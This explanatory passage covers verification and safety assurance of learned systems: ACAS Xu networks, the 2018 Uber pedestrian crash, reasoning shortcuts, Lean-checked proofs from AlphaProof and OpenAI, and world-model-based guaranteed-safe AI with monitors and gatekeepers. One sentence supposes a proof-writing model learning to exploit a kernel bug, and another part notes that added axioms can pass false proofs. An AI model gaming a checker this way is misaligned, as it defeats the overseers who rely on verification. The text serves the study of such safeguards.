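These collisions are consistent with the earlier simulations, in which the network had fewer near collisions than the table. A system can prevent many collisions and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened, as with the intruder from behind. The collisions also don't show that compression caused them, because Bak and Tran tested only the networks, and the table might make some of the same mistakes. Since the networks copy an early prototype, the collisions are not evidence that the standardised ACAS Xu is unsafe.

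A network can also fail an open-loop test and pass a closed-loop one, because a wrong turn for one second may do no harm if the next second's advice corrects it. Irfan, Julian and colleagues, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, trained 50 networks on a prototype for small drones. In some regions where the table gives the same advice throughout, a small change in the input could change a network's advice. Yet in a closed-loop analysis, they found that an aircraft following the networks would avoid collision, under their assumptions about how the aircraft move.

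### Keeping part of the table as a safety net

Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, treat the table as the specification. They identify where neural networks copy it badly and keep the table for those cases.

A check done before flight divides the possible situations into boxes whose corners are grid points of the table. A network passes in a box if the table also gives every piece of advice that the network can give there. DeepPoly, a fast verifier that calculates outer limits on a network's output, runs first. Because these limits are loose, DeepPoly can prove that the network passes in a box but otherwise returns "unknown". Slower, exact verifiers, including Reluplex, then check the remaining boxes.

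During flight, a small checking program works out which box the aircraft is in. If the network passed in that box, the system uses its advice; otherwise, it uses the stored piece of the table. For the networks that Damour and colleagues trained, the list of failed boxes took about 4 kilobytes. According to Pagetti (2023), a member of the group, neural networks cut the overall storage needed from 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes.

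The 4-kilobyte figure covers only part of the problem. Damour and colleagues fixed the two speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and assumed that the aircraft were at the same altitude. This left 304,000 boxes, which took the exact verifiers about two days or more to check. Including all speeds gives about 37 million boxes, 121 times as many, which would take at least eight months at the same rate on the same computer. Damour and colleagues argue that the speeds they chose are usually the worst case. However, many of the collisions Bak and Tran found were between a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, which is a reason to check other speeds.

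The safety net also reproduces any bad advice in the table, because it guarantees agreement with the table, not separation between aircraft. Its advantage is that it replaces a vague requirement, that the network should be safe, with one that a computer can check box by box. Authorities had already accepted the table but did not yet have a standard for machine learning in aircraft.

### What verifiers still cannot do

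*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks and still cites the ACAS Xu results as a sign that the technique could work on real networks. Exact verifiers of this kind still have the combinatorial problem, because they may have to check both states of any unit whose state they can't otherwise determine. Faster methods like DeepPoly scale better but return more "unknown" answers as their approximation errors build up through the layers.

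Bak and Tran's rounding works for networks of any size, but only if they have few inputs, because each added input multiplies the number of possible combinations. Five inputs with 100 possible values each give 10 billion combinations. A small image of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, gives 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports severe problems with both scale and specification for larger models. A language model with 100 billion weights has more than seven million times as many as one ACAS Xu network. Even a much faster verifier would need a precise statement to prove, and nobody can describe a pedestrian or a harmful answer with limits on five numbers. Zheng and colleagues also stress that a proof about a model is useful only if engineers can connect it to what the whole system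 must do, a connection that Bak and Tran found missing.

They recommend proving properties of the parts around the model instead. Their design uses a monitor that watches the learned controller and switches to a simpler, verified one when it detects danger. Damour and colleagues could build something similar because they had a complete table to fall back on and a list of exactly where the networks differed from it. A robot controlled by a language model usually has neither, so its engineers must first write a fallback that is safe in every situation where it might take over, and a monitor that recognises those situations in time.

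## The 2018 Uber crash: a failure between learned perception and written rules

The networks that keep aircraft apart receive distances, angles and speeds as numbers. A self-driving car first has to work out from its sensors what is around it, and any written driving rules it follows depend on the result. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed those seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

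The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own driving system. The system detected objects with radar, cameras and *lidar*, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", predicted the object's path, and planned the car's movements to avoid it. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The NTSB notes that such systems rely on machine learning. It describes the rules for prediction and braking in detail but does not describe how Uber's classifier worked.

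### From detection to impact

The car was travelling at about 45 mph and had begun to slow slightly for a planned right turn.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and not moving | None |
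| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Declares an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The system predicted an object's path from the usual goal of objects with that label and from the object's *tracking history*, its earlier positions. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane had the goal of travelling along the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the system predicted that it would stay where it was. Whenever a label changed, the system discarded the tracking history and was left with a single position, which isn't enough to calculate speed or direction. The woman walked across the road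 from left to right, but the system never predicted that she would cross it.

The system also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross, but only from their measured speed and only while it continued to classify them as pedestrians. It never classified the victim as one. In one passage, the NTSB attributes this failure to the lack of a crosswalk, but elsewhere it says the system could identify pedestrians and simply did not expect them to cross outside a crosswalk.

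In an emergency, the system's rules delayed its response by one second, which Uber called *action suppression*. The rules defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check that the hazard was real, or the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not if it could only soften the impact.

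Removing the delay would probably not have prevented the collision. At the permitted rate of build-up, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach their limit, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, immediate braking within both limits would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. The faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash would have cut it to between 20 and 25 mph.

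At 3.9 seconds, the woman had just entered the lane next to the car's, and the car was still 243 feet from the point of impact. Ordinary, steady braking at less than a third of g would have stopped it in that distance, but the prediction came so late that the situation had become an emergency.

### Who and what failed

| Fault | Where it lay | What Uber changed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alternated between vehicle, bicycle and other | Perception | In a simulation of the crash, new software labelled her a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact |
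| Each new label erased the tracking history | Prediction | The system keeps the history |
| Pedestrians had no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Prediction | Crossing there is a possible goal |
| The system delayed braking and would not brake hard merely to soften an impact | Written braking logic | Uber removed both restrictions |
| Volvo's own emergency braking was off | Organisation | It stays on |
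| One operator worked alone, with little supervision | Organisation | Two operators, and a camera that detects inattention |

Both prediction faults were also in written rules, so better perception was not the only possible fix. The simulation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Uber wrote the new software after the crash and tested it on a case it already knew.

Volvo's factory braking system could have been a backup, but Uber had switched it off. Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, varying the woman's walking speed and crossing angle. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

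The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's drug-impaired crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

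Uber's braking rules depended on the human operator during the one second in which the car did nothing. But people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable. Uber had reason to expect this. In less than a year it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it seldom reviewed the video from inside its cars. About five months before the crash, it had also begun to cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

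### Sensible rules, wrong symbols

Most of the prediction rules make sense if the labels are right. Vehicles usually travel along their lane, and an unknown object in the road may well be debris. Discarding an object's history is also reasonable if a new label means the sensors have found a different object. Together, the rules led the system to treat one person walking steadily as a series of new objects that were either stationary or driving along the road.

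Checking the rules alone would not have revealed this. Suppose engineers had proved that the car always brakes in time when it predicts that a pedestrian will enter its lane. The proof could have been correct, but it would not have applied in Tempe, because the system never identified a pedestrian.

Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception pass on each label with the evidence for it, how uncertain it is, how long it remains valid, and the conditions in which it is reliable. They also want components to report "unknown" instead of guessing. This helps only if the next component responds cautiously. Uber's system had an "unknown" label, but its prediction rules treated unknown objects as stationary.

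Distribution shift may explain the changing labels. A person walking beside a bicycle at night resembles both a pedestrian and a cyclist, and such scenes may have been rare in the training data, though the investigators did not report what the data contained. The system's failure to expect people to cross away from crosswalks is harder to excuse, because Uber trained its operators for exactly that, using motorised dummies on a closed course. A post on a system-safety mailing list, *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, argues that any proper process for identifying hazards would have shown that the object categories were unsuitable.

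### Reasoning shortcuts

In Tempe, the wrong labels led to the wrong behaviour, so a test with a similar scene could have exposed them. But a hybrid system can also make accurate decisions that obey its rules even though its network has attached the wrong meanings to the symbols in those rules. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) call this a *reasoning shortcut* in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*.

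It can happen because of how developers train such systems. A network takes a camera image and outputs concepts, such as "red light" and "pedestrian", and a set of rules then determines the action. Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so developers often supply only the correct action. The network can then learn to use the concepts in any way that produces that action.

The standard example comes from Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. The rule is to stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and the network learns to report pedestrians as red lights. Developers then reuse the network in an autonomous ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for people:

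| Scene | Network's report | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Nothing | Goes | Goes |
| Red light | Red light | Stops | Goes |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stops | Goes, wrongly |
| Red light and pedestrian | Red light | Stops | Goes, wrongly |

The ordinary car makes no mistakes, so its driving record cannot show the problem. If the car produced an explanation for stopping for a pedestrian, the stated reason would be a red light that wasn't there.

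Marconato and colleagues give a formula for counting the solutions that fit the training data, but this example is small enough to count by hand. The network can give any of four reports for each of the four scenes. It must report "nothing" for a clear road, or the car would stop without reason. For each of the other three scenes, it can give any of the other three reports and the car will still stop. That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to drive perfectly, and only one of them reports every scene correctly.

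Training the network on the ambulance's rule as well would help, whereas more pictures of the same four scenes would not, because all four are already included. With both rules, the network must report a red light on its own as "red light", since the ordinary car has to stop and the ambulance has to go. It must also report a pedestrian in any scene that has one. Only 4 of the 27 solutions remain, and they can be wrong only about whether a scene with a pedestrian also has a red light.

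Another remedy is to build the network so that each concept depends only on its own part of the input. If the presence of a pedestrian cannot affect the output for red lights, only the correct solution remains in this example. In experiments on two simple tasks, one with logical values and one with handwritten digits, shortcuts affected 83 to 100 per cent of the successful models, and this design eliminated them. The design was not enough when the training data left out many combinations of digits. It is also hard to apply to a street scene, because everything appears in one image.

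Results from real driving scenes are less clear-cut. The researchers trained a system to choose among four actions using 21 concepts, with a rule layer that guaranteed compliance with the safety constraints. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 100:

| Training | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
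| Correct actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

The system trained only on actions chose actions slightly better but identified the concepts in the scenes much less accurately. Some of the concept errors were probably ordinary mistakes, because even a network trained directly on the concepts scored only about 60. But for certain actions, the system trained only on actions reported the same concepts for every scene, as it would if it had learned a shortcut.

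Shortcuts also weaken formal verification, because a proof about reported pedestrians would again not cover pedestrians reported as something else. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that a shield's guarantees also depend on assumptions about perception. Checking those assumptions requires at least a test set of images in which people have labelled the concepts.

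### Hazards without a malfunction

Uber's system reported no sensor or software failure during the trip, and it delayed braking as its designers intended. The car industry treats hazards of this kind separately from malfunctions. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, such as when a sensor fails or a program departs from its design. ISO 21448 covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken, because the design is inadequate, a component's performance is too limited, or people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. It appeared as a preliminary specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022.

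Most of the faults in Tempe fall under ISO 21448. The missing goal for pedestrians was a gap in the specification, the unstable labels were a performance limitation, and the operator's inattention was foreseeable misuse. If the design had required the system to keep tracking histories and a programming error had erased them, that fault would have fallen under ISO 26262.

A common first step is to state the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Uber limited its tests around Tempe to mapped, non-highway routes at up to 45 mph, by day or night, without heavy rain or snow. The crash happened within all of these limits. They covered roads and weather but not what people on the road might do, so stating them did not reveal the assumption that nobody would cross away from a crosswalk. When Uber resumed testing that December, it kept to a one-mile loop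 in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

*Scenario testing* then looks for failures within the stated domain. Engineers pick a situation, such as a person crossing between junctions, and vary its details in simulation or on a track. Volvo's 20 versions of the crash are a small example. A fuller set might also vary the lighting, the person's clothing and whether they are pushing a bicycle, a pram or a wheelchair. These tests can find a dangerous case without waiting for it to occur on a public road, but someone has to think of the situation first. A simulation that starts with a correct list of objects would also miss the fault in Tempe, because it would skip the component that produced the wrong labels.

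### What miles driven can show

Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. If a fatal crash has a small chance *p* of happening in each mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* × *p* is about 3. Driving 560,000 miles without a death can therefore show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that deaths occur less than once in about 190,000 miles. People in the United States drive very roughly 100 million miles for each road death. Showing with the same confidence that the cars matched that rate would take about 300 million miles without a death.

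Even that calculation is generous, because it assumes that the software and the conditions stay the same, while developers change the software constantly. Uber's miles were also driven with an operator who could intervene, so they measured the car and the operator together. Minor crashes gave little warning either. In the previous 18 months, Uber's cars had been involved in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car.

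More frequent events provide evidence sooner. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, its cars had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than a benchmark for human drivers. Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, but companies must report such crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so others can check the counts. The result applies to the cities and conditions in which the cars drove.

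### Separate modules or one network

Uber's design was *modular*, with separate components for perception, prediction and planning. In an *end-to-end* design, developers train one network to control the car directly from sensor data. Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software reached customers in 2024. Its release notes describe a single network for city streets that learned from millions of video clips and replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code.

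An end-to-end network doesn't have to put a person with a bicycle into one of four categories, and it has no written rule that erases her history when the category changes. It can use details that a label leaves out, such as which way she is facing. But its design doesn't guarantee that it will use her earlier positions or predict that she will cross. Developers have to test for both, and if the car fails, they usually need to change the training because there is no single faulty rule to correct.

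The modular design made the Tempe investigation much easier. The NTSB could list when the system assigned each label and predicted each path, to within a tenth of a second, and show which rule produced the next error. With an end-to-end system, investigators can replay the sensor data and see what the car does when they move the pedestrian or remove the bicycle. These tests can reveal what affects the decision, but they may not show whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or detected her and predicted the wrong path.

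In late 2025 Waymo described a combination of the two. It trains its components together and lets them exchange learned numerical representations, but the system also produces explicit objects and road features, and a separate layer checks the planned path. This resembles the explicit scene description that Zheng and colleagues recommend, which tests, monitors and proofs can all use. The design allows written checks without reducing everything the components exchange to a few labels. However, if the planned path and the list of objects both depend on the same learned representation, one perception error can affect both the plan and the check.

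In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. That December, Waymo recalled its software because its taxis had passed stopped school buses. These cases don't show which design is safer, because the Teslas were supposed to have a driver supervising them while the taxis had none, and the companies use different sensors and drive in different places.

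They do show that a rule can be easy to write but hard to carry out. "Stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing" takes one line of code once the system has detected the bus and its flashing lights and determined that the law applies on this side of the road. Engineers can test that line separately in a modular design, but in an end-to-end design they have to test the behaviour of the whole car. Either way, they need tests that start with raw sensor data and end with the car's behaviour.

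## Machine-checked proofs, and the proposal to extend them to AI safety

Some answers are easy to check even when they are hard to find. Finding two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. The check works equally well whether the answer came from a mathematician, a neural network or a lucky guess. Nobody can quickly confirm, however, that a self-driving car has understood a street correctly.

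A *generate-and-check* design relies on this difference. An unverified learned model proposes an answer and evidence for it, and a small program written by people accepts or rejects the evidence. Even if the model is wrong most of the time, a checker that works correctly will reject its errors, so they only waste computing time. Mathematicians and AI companies now use this design for proofs, and some AI safety researchers want to extend it to systems that act in the physical world.

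### A model that proposes and a kernel that checks

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. The one that appears most often in recent AI work is Lean. Here is a complete theorem and proof in it:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b k m : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * k) (hb : b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  exists k + m
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
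```

The first three lines give the statement that, for any natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), if *a* is twice *k* and *b* is twice *m*, then *a* + *b* is twice some natural number *n*. In other words, the sum of two even numbers is even.

The last two lines are *tactics*, instructions for building the proof. The first gives *k* + *m* as the value of *n*, which leaves *a* + *b* = 2(*k* + *m*) to prove. The second replaces *a* with 2*k* and *b* with 2*m*, then expands the right-hand side to 2*k* + 2*m*. Both sides are now identical, so Lean accepts the proof. If the proof had used *k* × *m* instead, Lean would have reported an error.

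Tactics can be long programs with bugs, so Lean doesn't rely on them being correct. They produce a full proof in a much simpler language, and a small part of Lean called the *kernel* checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules. Anyone who trusts the kernel can accept the proof without trusting the person or program that wrote the tactics.

### How AlphaProof searches for proofs

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's combination of search and learning to proving theorems in Lean. The company announced the first results in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) and published the full method in Nature in November 2025. A position is a set of goals that still need proof, and a move is a tactic. Lean computes which goals remain after each tactic and detects when none are left. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates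 how many more steps the proof will take. Every step carries a small penalty, so the search favours short proofs.

Unlike a move in a board game, a tactic in a proof can split a goal into several parts, all of which must be proved. AlphaProof therefore scores a split by its hardest part, as domrigby (2025) explains in *AlphaProof Paper*, a set of notes on the method. Suppose one tactic leaves two parts that need about 3 and 12 more steps, and another leaves a single goal that needs about 8. Averaging the parts would favor the first tactic, at 7.5 steps, but AlphaProof scores it on the 12 steps and prefers the second.

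Training took place in stages:

1. The network learned from a large body of code and mathematical text, and then from proofs that people had written in Lean.
2. A second language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. It wrote many versions of each, which gave about 80 million formal statements.
3. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of these statements. Whenever Lean accepted one, the training procedure adjusted the network to make the successful tactics more likely.
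4. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated variations of the problem, such as simpler cases, and trained on those before returning to the original.

The translations in the second stage contained mistakes, but these did little harm. A mistranslated problem is still a definite statement, and a proof of it that Lean accepts is still a correct example to learn from. People also did not have to mark the proofs, because Lean checked them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on the difficulty of training a model on long proofs in ordinary language: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those."

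At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The students had two sessions of four and a half hours, but the systems took up to three days on some problems. People had also translated the problems into Lean by hand. A mistranslation would have mattered in the contest, unlike in training, because the resulting proof, though valid, would have been of the wrong statement.

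AlphaProof's network is as opaque as AlphaZero's. Chiatti and colleagues point out that it cannot explain why it proposes a particular lemma, an intermediate result on the way to the theorem. This opacity matters less than it would in a network that drives a car, because a bad lemma leads to a failed search instead of a false theorem.

### Seven hundred manuscripts, fewer than half of them checked

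AlphaProof works in Lean from the start. General-purpose language models usually find an argument in ordinary language first, and someone has to translate it into Lean before a kernel can check it. In 2025 an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal score on that year's Olympiad problems, but its proofs were in plain English, so three former medallists had to grade them.

By August 2026 OpenAI's models could also translate proofs into Lean. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results that an early version of OpenAI's Astra model found. People used the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and it then wrote a Lean version of each.

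On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger set of results, most of it less thoroughly checked. It posted 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model's attempts at about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that the manuscripts fall into 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The model therefore solved far fewer than 722 problems. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version could contain errors.

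OpenAI made the first withdrawals the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. A kernel reliably catches sign errors, but only if someone has written the argument in Lean.

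In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. If each family has one main result, roughly 156 have a formal proof and 216 do not. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but thought some of the unchecked ones would contain errors, possibly serious. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in and around his field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one of those had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

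These figures suggest that checking is now the slow part of the work, even in mathematics, the subject best suited to it. Some of the delay comes from the companies' own choices. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. A week before the release, an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to supply formal proofs wherever possible, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026).

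Outsiders also need access to a proof before they can check it. In late October OpenAI announced that a model had solved part of another famous problem, on the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it. Until others can read the proof or run it through a kernel, they have to rely on what OpenAI and its committee say about it.

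### Proving the wrong statement

A kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose a bank wants a guarantee that no customer's account is ever overdrawn, and someone writes:

```
theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : Nat) :
    0 ≤ balance - withdrawal :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts this, although nothing in it limits how much a customer can withdraw. The problem is the type `Nat`. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines subtraction on them to stop at zero, and 50 − 70 comes out as 0. The theorem is true, but it proves only that a natural number is never below zero. Replacing `Nat` with `Int`, the type for whole numbers that can be negative, makes 50 − 70 equal −20. The statement is then false, so nobody can prove it. Adding the condition that the withdrawal is no larger than the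 balance makes the statement true again, and the theorem then matches the bank's rule.

Such mistakes are common. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu et al., 2022) found that a language model translated 25.3 per cent of a set of competition problems perfectly into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant. People make these mistakes too. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined a standard collection of competition problems stated in both English and Lean, and found that the two versions did not match exactly for more than half of the problems.

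Ospanov and colleagues also tested the whole process, in which a system reads a problem in English, translates it and proves it. Other researchers had reported success rates of up to 97 per cent for translation and 69 per cent for proof, which together would give about 67 per cent, but the best combination got only 36 per cent of the problems right. After Ospanov and colleagues corrected the collection of problems, the best result rose to 70 per cent. Separate tests of the two steps had not revealed the shortfall, because a prover is scored as correct when it proves the statement it is given, even if that statement is wrong.

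The models that wrote the 2026 manuscripts are much better at Lean than the earlier models these figures describe, but mistranslation still happens. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, and published a 166-page paper alongside a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge, compares the two and finds that in one step, Lemma 8.6, the paper claims a stronger estimate than the Lean version proves. The Lean proof therefore doesn't verify the lemma as the paper states it.

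The result may still be true despite the mismatch. If the final theorem in Lean states the Navier–Stokes result correctly, the kernel's check of it holds whatever the paper contains. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a real solution, and that OpenAI has suggested its models may have found two different proofs. But people read the paper, and the Lean proof doesn't show that the paper's argument is correct.

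Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can therefore skip the proof and read the final statement and the definitions it depends on. That is far less work, but it still takes an expert. Anyone who wants to use the paper's method has to compare every step. Projects that collect formal statements also ask for help with errors. For example, the Reservoir page for *Formal Conjectures*, a shared library of unsolved problems in Lean, invites people to report and correct mistranslated problems.

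Even a correct proof may teach people little. The mathematicians NPR interviewed for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the Navier–Stokes proof was right, but James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any understanding from it.

### Added axioms and faults in the checker

A Lean file can also contain new *axioms*, statements that the kernel accepts without proof. After the line `axiom shortcut : False`, which asserts a contradiction, Lean will accept a proof of anything, including 2 + 2 = 5. A less obvious axiom might state a plausible lemma that the author couldn't prove. The placeholder `sorry`, which lets an author leave a gap and return to it later, has a similar effect, though Lean normally gives a warning.

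Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's ten proofs of August 2026 contained no `sorry`, and took this as a sign that every step was fully verified. But a file without `sorry` can still contain an added axiom, so this check isn't enough by itself. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Most ordinary mathematics needs only three standard axioms, so an extra one is easy to spot.

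The kernel might also have a bug that lets a false proof through. The kernel is small enough for specialists to read, and other programmers have written separate kernels from scratch. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) describes also running a proof through one of these independent kernels. A false proof would then pass only if both kernels shared a fault. This matters more when a learned model writes the proofs, because a model that found a bug by chance could learn to exploit it, much as H59 exploited Eurisko's credit records.

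These last two problems have good technical remedies, but no program can confirm that a statement matches what someone had in mind. This is a bigger problem when the statement is about the physical world instead of numbers.

### World model, specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose using generate-and-check for AI systems that act in the world. They describe a family of approaches with three parts in common:

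- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose a neural network controls the water level behind a dam, and decides every hour how much to release. Let *L* be the level in centimetres above some mark, *i* the rise caused by water flowing in over the hour, and *r* the fall caused by the release. The world model is:

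L′ = L + i − r, where i is between 0 and 3, and r is between 0 and 5

Here *L′* is the level an hour later. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100, where the dam would overflow. The engineers add one rule, that the controller must release at least 3 whenever the level is above 97. The proof has two cases:

1. If *L* is 97 or less, the inflow can raise it by at most 3, so *L′* is at most 100.
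2. If *L* is between 97 and 100, the release is at least 3 and cancels the largest possible inflow, so *L′* is no higher than *L*.

A lake that starts at 100 or below therefore stays there forever. The proof relies only on the release rule, not on the network, and a safety net can enforce that rule by opening the gates further whenever the network would release less than 3. The network can still do anything else, such as time releases to generate more electricity.

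Aviation already has something close to this. When Jeannin and colleagues proved which collision-avoidance advice is safe, their world model was a set of equations for climbing aircraft, their specification was a minimum separation, and their verifier was a theorem prover. Dalrymple and colleagues want similar guarantees for much more capable systems in much more complicated surroundings. People could not write all the models and proofs by hand, so AI would write many of them. People would audit the world model and the specification, and a small program would check the proof.

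The guarantee can be probabilistic. Suppose records suggest that the chance of a storm pushing the inflow above 3 is at most one in a million in any hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance of at least one such storm in a year is at most 8,760 in a million, or about 0.9 per cent. The verifier can then prove that the lake has at most a 0.9 per cent chance of overflowing in a year. This bound holds even if storms come in clusters, because adding up the hourly chances never underestimates the chance of at least one storm.

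Regulators can debate such a number, and if they decide that 0.9 per cent is too high, they can require a larger margin below the top of the dam. But a proof can't establish the figure of one in a million, which comes from river records and may be out of date if the climate has changed.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas, with Dalrymple as its director. The programme's central concept was a *gatekeeper*, a system that would check a more powerful AI's actions against a world model and a specification before allowing them. One part of the programme would produce languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs, a second would train AI to use them, and a third would test the results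 on practical problems such as balancing an electricity grid.

ARIA originally planned to fund a new organisation to develop the specialised AI. It has since shifted towards the languages and software for mathematical assurance, as general-purpose models became able to do much of the formal work themselves. The mathematical results of 2026 make this choice look reasonable. They also suggest that the hardest part of the programme is describing the world, which mathematicians can mostly avoid.

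### Can anyone write the world model?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that a proof applies only to a symbolic model, not to the world itself. He does not expect adequate models soon for many of the dangers people worry about most. For example, guaranteeing that a new molecule is harmless would require a model of human biology far more detailed than any that exists.

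Proponents reply that a safety proof needs limits on what can happen, and that these are much easier to obtain than predictions. The dam's world model contains a range for the inflow rather than a weather forecast. The engineers can widen the range when they are unsure, much as the spacecraft researchers allowed both possibilities when their tool couldn't settle a question about Remote Agent's counters.

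But wider limits can make every controller fail the check, even one that would work well in practice. If the engineers allow an inflow of up to 6, and the gates can release at most 5, a full lake may overflow whatever the controller does. Keeping the lake lower only delays this, because the model allows an inflow of 6 every hour indefinitely. The engineers must then find a tighter model, perhaps one that limits the total inflow over a week, or install larger gates.

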